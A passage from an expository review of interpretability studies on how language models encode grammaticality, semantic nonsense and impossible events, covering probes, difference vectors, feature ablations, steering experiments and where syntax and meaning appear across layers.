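Information about grammar seems to be spread widely across the models' neurons rather than confined to a tiny module, though some neurons carry much more of it than others. Even random sets of neurons gave better results than chance, and the selected neurons did clearly better than random ones only when the sets became very small.

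The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47), and giving the probe the log-probability as an extra input did not consistently improve it. A regression can also recover much of the log-probability from the hidden states, so they evidently contain information about both grammaticality and string probability, and the grammar probe mostly uses information other than string probability.

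### A single direction for grammar

Jane Li and Najoung Kim used a cruder probe and more controls in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. Their probe is a difference vector, $\theta$, which points from the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences to that of grammatical ones. They subtracted the overall average from each sentence's hidden state to get $h$, and classified the sentence as grammatical if $\theta^\top h$ was positive. The probe has no weights to optimise, and they used the final layer throughout rather than searching for the best one. A probe this simple is unlikely to find a distinction that the model doesn't represent. Li and Kim applied it to 25 base models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters.

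They first fitted $\theta$ on a mixture of example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on each of the 67 BLiMP datasets. A probe "succeeded" on a dataset if it did significantly better than probes fitted on shuffled labels and beat them by at least 5 percentage points. The number of successes ranged from 9 datasets (13.4 percent) in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 63 (94.0 percent) in the largest, Qwen3-14B. In every other model, probes succeeded on at least 27.

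In the five strongest models, the probes that counted as successful averaged only 66.6 percent accuracy on English, where guessing would give 50. The direction carries information about grammar, but it would make a poor grammar checker. The probes also missed some kinds of error across the models. Li and Kim can't say whether the models fail to represent those errors or represent them in a form that a difference of averages can't detect.

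When the probe compared the two sentences of a pair, it was up to 13.4 points less accurate than string probability in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in large ones. Wang and colleagues reported a more favourable comparison for their probe, probably because they tuned it and picked its layer.

To see when the signal appears, Li and Kim used sentence pairs where the error has a definite location. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error becomes certain at "likes". As expected, probes fitted on the preceding token did not detect the error. Probes fitted at the error itself or at the end of the sentence detected it.

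Probes trained on one kind of error also worked on others. Li and Kim trained a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested it on all 40. At the final token, excluding tests on the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so each probe partly learned features specific to its own kind of error. Similar sentence lengths and shared vocabulary explained some of the variation in accuracy but did not account for the transfer.

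The control described earlier, fitting the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, did little to reduce accuracy. The worst-affected model lost 3.19 points, and another gained 6.12. Choosing sentences so that probability agreed with grammar also made little difference, with changes between −2.6 and +1.5 points. Together with the weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found, these results are good evidence that the grammar direction represents more than string probability.

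### Grammar among nonsense sentences

A direction can be independent of probability and still respond to anything unacceptable, including nonsense. To check for this, Li and Kim tested grammar probes on 26 datasets whose sentences contrast in something other than grammaticality. Six datasets pair categories from *Shades of Zero*, such as impossible and inconceivable events. The others contrast true statements with false ones, or sentences that people rated high with those they rated low on properties such as how easy they are to picture.

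Grammar probes succeeded on 11.2 percent of these tests, and probes fitted on the other properties succeeded on 11.5 percent of the grammar tests. Probes fitted on one grammar dataset and tested on another succeeded 55.9 percent of the time. So the overlap between grammar and the other properties is small, and it was concentrated in a few datasets. These averages combine nonsense with factual truth and emotional tone, so they don't show how a grammar probe classifies nonsense in particular.

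SCaMP comes closer. Every sentence in its implausible version breaks a selectional restriction on a verb, whether or not its grammar is correct. These invented sentences show what that does to two imaginary detectors:

| Sentence | Detector of bad grammar | Detector of anything odd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher praises the girls. | no response | no response |
| The teacher praise the girls. | responds | responds |
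| The spoon praises the clouds. | no response | responds |
| The spoon praise the clouds. | responds | responds |

A detector of grammaticality and a detector of anything odd behave identically on the plausible sentences. On the implausible ones, the oddness detector responds to both members of the pair, so it does not distinguish the grammatical one. The test therefore depends on how the probe handles fluent nonsense such as "The spoon praises the clouds."

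Li and Kim fitted probes on plausible sentences and tested them on plausible and implausible versions. Accuracy was an average of 1.06 points lower on the implausible sentences, and no model's accuracy fell by more than 4.34 points. Probes that succeeded on a plausible dataset also succeeded on its implausible counterpart about 90 percent of the time. The probes must be responding mainly to grammar and slightly to plausibility.

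This doesn't quite show that grammatical nonsense scores as high as grammatical sense. Li and Kim subtracted an average hidden state before probing. If that average came from the implausible sentences themselves, subtracting it would have removed any fixed penalty for nonsense. The result would then show only that the probe can still detect grammaticality among nonsense sentences. Scoring "The teacher praises the girls" and "The spoon praises the clouds" on the same scale would show whether nonsense scores lower.

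The result also leaves open whether the models encode elsewhere that the sentences are nonsense. A grammar direction that ignores meaning could exist with or without a separate direction for plausibility.

### Projecting out other properties

The small overlap with other properties raises the possibility that it is what makes the grammar probe work. To find out, Li and Kim removed it. Let $\phi$ be the difference vector for another property, such as plausibility. The part of $\theta$ that points along $\phi$ is its projection, and subtracting the projection gives a new probe:

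$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

In two dimensions, with $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $\phi = (2, 0)$, the projection of $\theta$ onto $\phi$ is $(3, 0)$ and the new probe is $(0, 4)$. Moving a hidden state along $\phi$ now has no effect on the score. If $\theta$ had pointed in the same direction as $\phi$, the new probe would have been the zero vector.

Li and Kim tried setting $\phi$ to the average of the difference vectors from all 26 datasets. Averaging can dilute a property that only a few datasets share, so they also tried the single difference vector most similar to $\theta$. With either choice, the new probes detected grammar about as well as the originals.

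The control condition tests whether that result arose only because removing one direction out of thousands never does much damage. Li and Kim repeated the procedure with $\phi$ set to the average of 26 difference vectors from other grammar datasets, and the probes fell to chance. Subtracting one direction can therefore reduce a probe to chance when the two share a signal. The control also supports the idea that different grammatical errors share a direction, since removing what the other errors have in common left almost no useful signal for the error under test.

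The outcomes differ so much because the angle between $\theta$ and $\phi$ differs. If the cosine of that angle is $c$, subtraction leaves $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of the length of $\theta$, which is 98 percent when $c$ is 0.2 and 44 percent when $c$ is 0.9. The test therefore largely measures how closely the two directions align. It removes only one direction at a time, so information about plausibility along other directions remains.

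Li and Kim also took probes fitted to English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese, using five of the strongest models. Success rates dropped only slightly in the Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Only some models, therefore, seem to have a grammar direction common to several languages. The probing results also may not extend to LLM judges, which usually have more than 14 billion parameters and are trained to follow instructions. Neither probing study included a model of either kind.

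### Deleting features that respond to errors

Neither study changed a hidden state to test the effect on the model's behavior, so neither shows that models use the grammar direction. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) did intervene, but on sparse autoencoder features rather than a probe's direction. They looked for features that become active at a grammatical error and lower the probability of the sentence. Such features would be a counterpart inside the model of $g$, the variable in Hu and colleagues' framework that marks whether the wording contains an error.

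They used BLiMP pairs from 13 phenomena and six models: GPT-2, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. For each feature $j$, they averaged the difference in activity between the ungrammatical and grammatical sentences over all pairs and tokens:

$$\Phi_j = \text{mean}\left(z_{j,\text{bad}} - z_{j,\text{good}}\right)$$

They set the features with the highest scores to zero, measured the log-probability of each sentence again, and compared the outcome with deleting the same number of random features. A true error detector had to meet three conditions at the same layer:

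- Deleting it makes ungrammatical sentences more probable.
- Deleting it leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
- Deleting it helps ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

Many features met the condition on ungrammatical sentences, and in two of the Gemma models this held for all 13 phenomena. But only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, significantly met all three conditions together, and no single feature covered every phenomenon.

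The usual problem was that deleting features also changed the probability of grammatical sentences. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, deletion raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. Features like these seem to affect the probability the model assigns to text in general. Deleting only the highest-scoring feature did not solve the problem.

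The condition comparing the two kinds of sentence is harder to interpret. Hardy and Padó describe it as a comparison of effects, but they report the difference in log-probability that remains after deletion, which depends heavily on the difference before deletion. In anaphor agreement, GPT-2 initially favours the grammatical sentence by about 3.8 log units, so a modest intervention could not reverse the preference and meet the condition. Comparing the changes themselves gives a less severe result. Deletion shifted GPT-2's preference towards the ungrammatical sentence in 12 of the 13 phenomena, though often only slightly, and at layers that Hardy and Padó had selected because they passed the most conditions. The features are therefore somewhat selective, but far from dedicated error detectors.

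This is compatible with the probing results. A direction across thousands of numbers can reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even if no small set of features corresponds to it, and Wang and colleagues found information about grammar in random sets of neurons. Hardy and Padó suggest that the relevant features may be spread over several layers, or that the autoencoders merged them with others. A more direct test would be to steer a model along Li and Kim's direction and check whether its grammar gets worse while its sentences still make sense.

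## How models represent nonsense and impossibility

Li and Kim's grammar direction works almost as well on nonsense as on sensible sentences, but models may still represent the nonsense elsewhere in their hidden states. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Michael Lepori, Jennifer Hu and colleagues looked for such a representation using the probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events from *Shades of Zero*. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, they found directions that generally separate these categories at least as well as string probability does. It is less clear whether any of these directions represents nonsense itself, because the inconceivable sentences also contain a different kind of noun from the others.

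### One vector for each pair of categories

To separate impossible events from inconceivable ones, Lepori and colleagues ran matched sentences through a model, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". They recorded the hidden state of the final full stop in each, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over all $n$ pairs:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{impossible}} - h_i^{\text{inconceivable}}\right)$$

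Given a new pair, they compute $\bar{v}^\top h$ for both sentences and label the one with the higher value impossible. Invented hidden states with only two numbers each are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Opening | Impossible ending | Inconceivable ending | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone baked a cake inside... | a freezer: (4, 1) | a sigh: (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Someone chilled a drink using... | fire: (2, 5) | yesterday: (1, 2) | (1, 3) |

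The average difference is (2, 1). Suppose the hidden state is (3, 0) for washing hair with a rainbow and (0, 4) for washing it with applause. The projections are 6 and 4, so the method correctly picks the rainbow as the impossible event. Much of what the two sentences share, such as the hair and the washing, cancels out in the subtraction. The task is also fairly easy, since the method only has to order two sentences and would be right half the time by guessing.

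The team computed a separate vector for each of the six possible pairs of categories. They chose the layer by cross-validation, which means fitting the vector on four fifths of the pairs, testing it on the rest, and rotating until every pair has served as a test. They compared the vectors with three other ways of ordering a pair:

- String probability, with the less plausible category expected to be less probable.
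- A principal component, one of the three directions along which hidden states vary most in ordinary Wikipedia text.
- A random direction.

The principal components and random directions went through the same search over layers, so the search alone can't explain an advantage for the difference vectors.

### Tests on other kinds of sentence

A vector fitted on freezers and sighs might recognise little else. The team therefore tried the vectors, without refitting them, on sentences from three other studies:

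- Goulding and colleagues (2024) included events that are impossible for reasons such as biology, as in "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings."
- Kauf's role swaps turn "The teacher bought the laptop" into "The laptop bought the teacher."
- Vega-Mendoza and colleagues (2021) gave the nonsensical sentence the word that suits the topic. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, while the same sentence ending in "traveler" is merely unusual.

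In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors matched or beat string probability on every comparison possible with these sentences. The vectors ranked improbable and impossible events correctly about 85 percent of the time, according to Brown University's news release about the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026).

The role swaps and the microscope pairs are both adversarial in that they defeat an obvious shortcut. Only the difference vectors did well on both. String probability did well on the role swaps but was "systematically misled" on the microscope pairs, while principal components did well on the microscope pairs but not on the role swaps.

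The difference vectors succeed on the microscope pairs, so the hidden states contain at least some of the relevant knowledge. String probability may have failed on similar pairs in the study by Michaelov and colleagues because the models give that knowledge too little weight when predicting the next word.

The result is also evidence that the vectors track more than string probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* found that hidden states do carry much of that probability, but a vector that tracked only string probability would have made the same mistakes as string probability on the microscope pairs.

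None of the three test sets contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the team never tested the vector that separates the two on other kinds of sentence. The vectors that did work on new nonsense sentences separate nonsense from probable or improbable events. They could reflect only how strange an event is, rather than a distinct category for nonsense.

### The break at 2 billion parameters

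The six smaller models' difference vectors were always less accurate than those of the larger models and sometimes less accurate than string probability, notably at telling probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues infer from this failure, for the smaller models only, that there is "not one direction" covering violations of both animacy and concreteness.

Size may not be the whole explanation. Four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, while the larger ones come from the much newer Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. Newer models also differ in the amount and quality of their training data. The 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 allow a fairer comparison, but two models are little evidence for where a threshold lies.

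### The order in which the distinctions appear

To see how the categories develop, the team returned to the *Shades of Zero* sentences and measured cross-validated accuracy in models of different sizes, at successive layers, and in snapshots of OLMo-2-7B taken during training. The order was broadly the same each time:

1. Inconceivable events separate from everything else.
2. Probable events separate from impossible ones.
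3. Probable events separate from improbable ones.
4. Improbable events separate from impossible ones.

Surprisal showed a similar order over training, as *Shades of Zero* had reported. But surprisal hardly changed with model size, whereas the difference vectors clearly improved in larger models.

Nonsense comes first, even though a person has to understand a sentence before noticing that it makes no sense. Lepori and colleagues suggest that models pick up on statistical signs of broken selectional restrictions. The difference in noun type that may explain the surprisal results could also explain this order, since early in training and in its early layers, a model might detect an abstract noun where a container belongs.

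The same shortcut doesn't work for telling improbable events from impossible ones. To separate chilling a drink with snow from chilling it with fire, a model needs to know something about snow and fire. This distinction appears last, and it is probably the better evidence that the models have learned how the world works.

### How closely the vectors match human sorting

People sometimes disagree with the researchers' labels. In Brown University's example, some people might call cleaning a floor with a hat impossible, while others might call it merely unlikely. The team asked whether the vectors reflect such disagreements.

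They reduced each sentence to three numbers by projecting it onto three of the vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict what share of people had put the sentence in each category, leaving the sentence under test out of the fit. The examples below come from Gemma-2-9B. Each figure is the share of people who called the event possible, or a regression's prediction of that share.

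| "Someone is about to..." | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from string probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

String probability barely distinguishes the car from the cloud, and predictions based on it stay almost entirely between 0.57 and 0.70. The sleepless events are especially useful because hours, days and years are the same kind of noun. A model that represented only the type of noun could not distinguish these events, yet the predictions from the vectors fall from 0.94 to 0.25 across them.

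The team picked these examples as illustrations, but the pattern held across three full datasets. Predictions from the vectors correlated better with people's answers than the baselines' predictions did, had smaller errors, and were better at identifying the sentences people disagreed about. String probability was at a disadvantage because it gave the regression only one number, while the vectors gave it three. The principal components and random directions also gave it three numbers and still did worse than the vectors.

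Lepori says in the news release that when people split evenly between "impossible" and "improbable", the models assigned "roughly 50% probability as well". That probability comes from the regression the team fitted to human answers. The hidden states contain enough information to predict where people disagree, but this doesn't mean the models themselves are uncertain about the same sentences.

### What the impossible–inconceivable vector seems to measure

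To find out what the vectors measure, the team correlated the projections with people's ratings of the same sentences. Most of the ratings came from a set of 2,000 short sentences that people had scored for properties such as grammaticality, emotional tone, whether the sentence makes sense, and imageability (how easy it is to picture).

The probable–improbable vector tracked how likely people thought an event was. The improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, imageability, making sense and grammaticality. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with imageability and with whether a sentence brought physical objects or places to mind.

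Lepori and colleagues hypothesize from this that people may distinguish the inconceivable from the impossible by trying to imagine what is described. A cake in a freezer is easy to picture even though it will never bake there, but a cake inside a sigh is hard to picture. The philosopher David Hume similarly connected conceivability with imagination.

A less interesting explanation is that the vector measures how concrete the words are. It was fitted on pairs where one ending is usually a physical object and the other is not, so we would expect it to correlate with physical objects. "The committee postponed its decision on fairness" is also hard to picture but makes perfect sense. If the vector represented nonsense, we would expect it to correlate with the ratings of whether a sentence makes sense, provided that a fair number of the 2,000 sentences don't. A direct test would be to use the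 same abstract nouns in sentences that make sense, such as "She hid her relief inside a sigh", and see whether the vector still groups those sentences with the nonsense.

### Steering models towards nonsense

These results concern what can be read from the hidden states. To test whether the vectors also affect behaviour, the team steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentence beginnings, such as "Someone fed the child with a...". They added a vector pointing from probable events towards one of the other three categories, at every position in one layer. They tried multiplying the vector by 3 and by 5, and chose 5 because the results looked better.

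For each beginning, they took the five most likely next tokens and let the model continue each for four more tokens. They then cut the continuation where a full stop was most probable. Some of the resulting endings were:

| Beginning | Model | No steering | Towards impossible | Towards inconceivable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone fed the child with a... | Gemma | spoon, bottle of milk | new song, snake | smile, team |
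| Someone protected the garden with a... | Gemma | fence, net | cloud, virus | smile, family |
| Someone treated the wound using a... | Llama | tourniquet, topical antibiotic | bottle, Japanese | number, The |
| Someone hit the ball with a... | Llama | bat, golf club | boat, golf course | hammer, bat |

Some of these are what the experiment was meant to produce. Nobody can hit a ball with a golf course, and treating a wound with a number is a category mistake. Steering towards the improbable also produced "Someone protected the garden with a giant inflatable".

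Others are failures. Llama's "using a The" is broken English, and some of Gemma's endings contained stray web formatting code. All five of Llama's "inconceivable" ways to hit a ball were physical objects that could hit one, including the bat it had suggested without steering.

Gemma's endings are more revealing because some of its "inconceivable" completions are ordinary sentences, such as "Someone fed the child with a smile" and "Someone fixed the car with a smile". "Smile" and "team" each appeared as endings for three of the four published Gemma beginnings. The vector seems to have pushed the model towards a few words that don't name tools, whether or not they made the sentence nonsensical. We would expect this if the vector mostly encodes the type of noun.

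The team measured success by the surprisal of the first five generated tokens, as scored by the same model without steering. They did not have anyone sort the endings into categories. Surprisal was lowest without steering and rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, the same order as in *Shades of Zero*, and the team took this as a sign that steering had worked. But broken text also has high surprisal, as does a sensible but unusual ending like "smile". The team also did not report steering with a random vector of the same size, which might have raised surprisal too.

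Even the order of the three categories may reflect the vectors' lengths rather than their meaning. The paper describes multiplying the vectors by a constant but not rescaling them to the same length. Inconceivable sentences differ most from probable ones, so the vector between them may well be the longest. It would then disturb the model most, and surprisal would rise in the same order whatever the vectors meant.

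Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right. Other work on steering also gives reasons for caution about an experiment on two models. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that many steering methods fail outside the setting that produced them. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues found in *Steering off Course* that the effects of three other methods varied substantially across up to 36 models.

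A better test would score the intended change separately from damage to the text. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an LLM judge gives each steered response one score for the requested behaviour and another for coherence. However, the coherence score combines logical consistency with fluency, and a test of nonsense would need to score these separately. If steering towards nonsense works, people should classify more of the endings as inconceivable, but the grammar should stay intact.

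Another option is to measure a judgment instead of free text, because a changed judgment is much clearer evidence than a rise in surprisal. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) computed one difference vector for whether a model judges a statement true and another for whether it judges an argument logically valid. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, adding either vector at a late layer changed the corresponding judgment almost every time, while adding it at an early layer had almost no effect.

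But across the models studied, the plausibility vector also biased judgments of validity, and the validity vector biased judgments of plausibility. People make a similar mistake when they accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion, as in "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". A direction can therefore control a judgment and still mix two properties that ought to be separate.

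### Is nonsense one direction or several?

The inconceivable sentences in these experiments break two selectional restrictions. "Baking a cake inside a sigh" requires a physical object but has an abstract noun, while "The laptop bought the teacher" requires an animate buyer but has a machine. In the larger models, vectors fitted on violations of concreteness also detected violations of animacy. These vectors can't be responding only to abstract nouns, since the laptop sentence has none. The two kinds of violation must share something in the hidden states, though it could be only general strangeness.

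The human sorting data suggest that the models represent more than how strange a sentence is. Removing any one of the three projections made the regression significantly worse at predicting how people sorted the *Shades of Zero* sentences into four categories. If the models placed every sentence on a single scale from normal to absurd, the three projections would largely duplicate one another. On the other two datasets, where people chose between only two labels, removing one projection made no significant difference.

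The two kinds of violation may not belong together. Kauf and Michaelov both call the laptop sentence impossible, whereas Lepori and colleagues call it inconceivable. A laptop buying a teacher would be easy to draw as a cartoon, unlike a cake inside a sigh. If the impossible–inconceivable vector tracks imageability, it should group the laptop sentence with the impossible events, even though Lepori and colleagues label it inconceivable.

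People's judgments of nonsense also depend on context. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked crowd workers to rate 200 sentences from five datasets of semantically odd text, first alone and then after a short context written by a language model. They count 45.5 percent as purely nonsensical without context and 24.5 percent with it. The first figure must include sentences that only some raters called nonsensical, since the ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale. Sentences with animacy violations, such as "Every pie knows Eva", got the lowest ratings without context. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale after a context described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run. A vector fitted on isolated sentences may therefore measure how much help a sentence needs from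 its context rather than whether it could ever make sense.

Even a single restriction may depend on more than one mechanism. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the connections that make a model expect a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". They copied the activity of selected connections from one prompt into the other and measured how much of the preference transferred. In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74 percent of the connections accounted for at least 85 percent of the effect, while in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B the share was between 7 and 13 percent. Disabling the 20 most important connections almost eliminated the preference in all four models.

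These sets of connections usually kept working when Punzo and colleagues changed either the sentences or the kind of noun the model had to predict. When they changed both, the sets' accuracy fell to between 5 and 52 percent, while the complete models still reached 84 to 94 percent. The models must therefore handle animacy partly through other connections in other settings. The study examined how models predict a suitable noun, and they may detect an unsuitable one differently. Still, if animacy alone is this spread out, one compact mechanism seems unlikely to cover every kind of nonsense.

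A statement can also contradict itself without breaking any selectional restriction. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) wrote 85 statements based on 17 philosophical puzzles and gave them to Gemma 3 4B, a model trained to follow instructions. The statements included contradictions (such as the claim that an object is both red all over and not red), paradoxes ("This sentence is false") and coherent statements on the same topics.

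A linear probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at the eighteenth of 34 layers (chance is 0.5). All variants of a puzzle went into the same split, so the probe was never tested on a rewording of a statement from its training data. Probes that used only the number of tokens, or the words and letter sequences in the statement, scored no higher than 0.54. The model's own answers were cruder, labeling 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. It seemed better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying the kind of problem.

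The study is small, and every coherent statement was written as a control for an incoherent one, so the probe may have detected some other difference between the two sets. Lee also did not steer the model or compare the probe with Lepori's vectors. That comparison would be useful because the sentence about the red object doesn't use an abstract noun as a container or an inanimate object as a buyer. If a vector fitted on the sentences about cakes and sighs detected it, the vector would have to be responding to something more general than a broken selectional restriction.

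## Where syntax and meaning sit across the layers

Most of the probes and vectors described so far worked at a single layer, often the one that gave the best results. If models handled grammar in some layers and meaning in others, choosing the right layer would partly separate the two. Studies that compare layers mostly find that grammar becomes readable earlier than meaning but usually stays readable afterwards, so the layers with the most information about meaning also contain plenty about grammar.

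### The layers where errors first stand out

Early evidence came from BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, and from its relatives. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, looked for the layer at which an error first makes a hidden state unusual. Models produce word probabilities only at the final layer, so the team needed a substitute for surprisal in the layers below. They ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through each model and computed the mean $\mu_\ell$ and covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ of the hidden states at each layer $\ell$. Together these describe a bell-shaped cloud of normal hidden states. The score of a new token grows as its hidden state $h$ moves away from the centre of the cloud:

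$$G_\ell = -\log \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)$$

The team added up the scores of all the tokens in a sentence and compared normal sentences with anomalous ones. The clearest results came from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with 12 layers and more training data:

| Anomaly | Normal sentence | Changed word | Where the anomaly stands out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical | The cats won't eat the food that Mary gives them. | eating | from layers 3–4 |
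| Semantic | The cats won't eat the food that Mary gives them. | bake | from about layer 9 |
| Commonsense | Prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime. | sheriffs | at no layer |

This split between early and late layers did not appear in BERT or in a third model, XLNet, where only the grammatical errors stood out. Even in RoBERTa, sentences that break a selectional restriction, such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", stood out in early layers, as grammatical errors did. Li and colleagues therefore leave open whether the split is really between syntax and semantics, and note that researchers once divided brain responses the same way and later found exceptions.

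The commonsense result shows a limit of the method. When the team hid the critical word and had RoBERTa predict it, the model ranked words like "defendants" above words like "sheriffs" in 94 percent of the pairs. The hidden-state score picked the right sentence 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. RoBERTa evidently encoded the relevant knowledge, but an implausible event did not make its hidden states unusual.

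Later work suggests that syntactic information is concentrated in some layers rather than confined to them. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformers. Most of the 56 probing studies that located syntactic information found it strongest in the middle layers, but they typically didn't describe it as absent elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues favour the view that the layers transform information gradually, in overlapping stages. This is less certain for the much larger models now in use, because BERT and its variants supply 58 percent of the results in their database.

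*In Machina N400*, a small study by Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), tested Phi-2, a text-generating Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on sensible and nonsensical sentences. All 1,520 sentences followed one template, such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and the same sentence ending in "sunlight". A probe distinguished the two kinds significantly better than chance only in layers 18 to 30, and did best at layer 22, with an AUC of 0.72.

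This fits the late response to semantic anomalies in RoBERTa, but it is weak evidence about where detection begins, because the probe received only one number per sentence, the average of all the values in its hidden states. A probe given the full hidden states might well have succeeded at an earlier layer. In layers 1 to 6, the hidden states of the nonsense sentences did vary along slightly more directions than those of the sensible ones, but this may only mean that the nonsense endings were a more varied set of nouns. The study also included no grammatical errors, so it can't show whether Phi-2 registers grammar in earlier layers than meaning.

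### Grammar and conceptual knowledge in newer models

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared form and meaning directly. They trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B, in both the base versions and the chat versions that follow instructions. All the tests used minimal pairs:

| | English | Chinese | German |
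| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | BLiMP, 67,000 pairs | CLiMP, 16,000 pairs | DistilLingEval, 8,000 pairs |
| Meaning | COMPS, 49,340 pairs | COMPS-ZH, 49,340 pairs | COMPS-DE, 49,340 pairs |

COMPS tests whether a model knows which things have which properties. For example, it pairs "A whisk adds air to a mixture" with "A cup adds air to a mixture". Native speakers corrected the machine-translated Chinese and German versions.

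Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token. Some probes can succeed by exploiting quirks of a dataset, so the team also trained one on random vectors and lowered the real score when the random one did well. If $P$ is the probe's score and $B$ is the score on random vectors, the corrected score is

$$P_{\text{corrected}} = 2P(1 - B)$$

A probe that scores 0.90 keeps its full score if random vectors give 0.50, but drops to 0.72 if they give 0.60.

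The probes scored higher on form than on meaning in all six models and in all three languages, and they generally reached 95 percent of their best score at an earlier layer for form. Scores declined gradually from syntax to word forms, then to phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, and finally to conceptual knowledge. Training the models to follow instructions hardly changed what the probes could detect, which is some reason to think that results from base models also apply to chat models of this size.

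The probes also detected much more than the models' answers showed. At the last layer, the probes scored 97 percent on syntax. When He and colleagues asked the models which of two sentences was better, they scored 56.1 percent, where guessing would give 50.

Another study with the same first author, *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-2 XL needed about 14 layers to capture syntax, 16 for word forms and 20 for phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. These differences are small for a 48-layer model. On 26 of the 67 datasets in BLiMP, a set of grammar tests, a classifier scored above 0.9 using only an average of fixed word vectors, which contains no information about word order, so the study excluded those datasets before comparing layers. The comparison of form and meaning seems to have kept at least one such test, ellipsis, which a probe could solve before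 the first transformer layer. Form may therefore appear early partly because some of the tests need no grammar.

The meaning tests are also harder because they cover a wider range of facts. Doing well on COMPS requires information about 521 concepts and 3,592 properties, whereas each BLiMP dataset repeats one kind of error a thousand times. Lower scores on COMPS could therefore reflect the amount of information required rather than how well models encode meaning in general.

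### Isolating syntax and meaning by averaging

Instead of comparing correct sentences with faulty ones, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared sentences that share a structure with sentences that share a meaning. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. One of their roughly 2,000 sentences is "We must carefully observe the rules":

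| Relation to the original | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Same structure | We can barely see the stars; You could neatly arrange the items; She will kindly assist the newcomers |
| Translation | Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas; Wir müssen die Regeln sorgfältig beachten |
| Paraphrase | The rules must be followed with care |

Sentences count as having the same structure if their parts of speech come in the same order, which here is pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner and plural noun.

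1. Average the hidden states of sentences with that sequence, leaving out the original. Their meanings differ and should roughly cancel out, so the average mostly represents syntax.
2. Average the hidden states of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The languages differ in words and structure, so the average $t$ mostly represents meaning.
3. Remove one of the averages from the original's hidden state by projection, as Li and Kim did with their grammar probes.
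4. Measure how similar the originals are to their paraphrases, or to sentences with the same structure, before and after the removal.

Subtracting the whole average $t$, instead of projecting it out, can make a sentence and its paraphrase look more alike than they are. If both contain very little of $t$, the subtraction adds the same new component, $-t$, to each.

The similarity measure compares neighbourhoods. Suppose that, among the originals, the nearest neighbour of the sentence about rules is sentence 17. The team then looks at the paraphrases and ranks them by their distance from "The rules must be followed with care". If the paraphrase of sentence 17 comes first, the two neighbourhoods agree. They repeat this for every sentence and in both directions. With $N$ sentences and average ranks $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ for the two directions, the similarity is

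$$1 - \frac{\bar r_1 + \bar r_2}{N}$$

Unrelated sets give average ranks of about $N/2$ and a similarity of 0, while perfect agreement gives almost exactly 1. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means the neighbour ranks about 300th on average.

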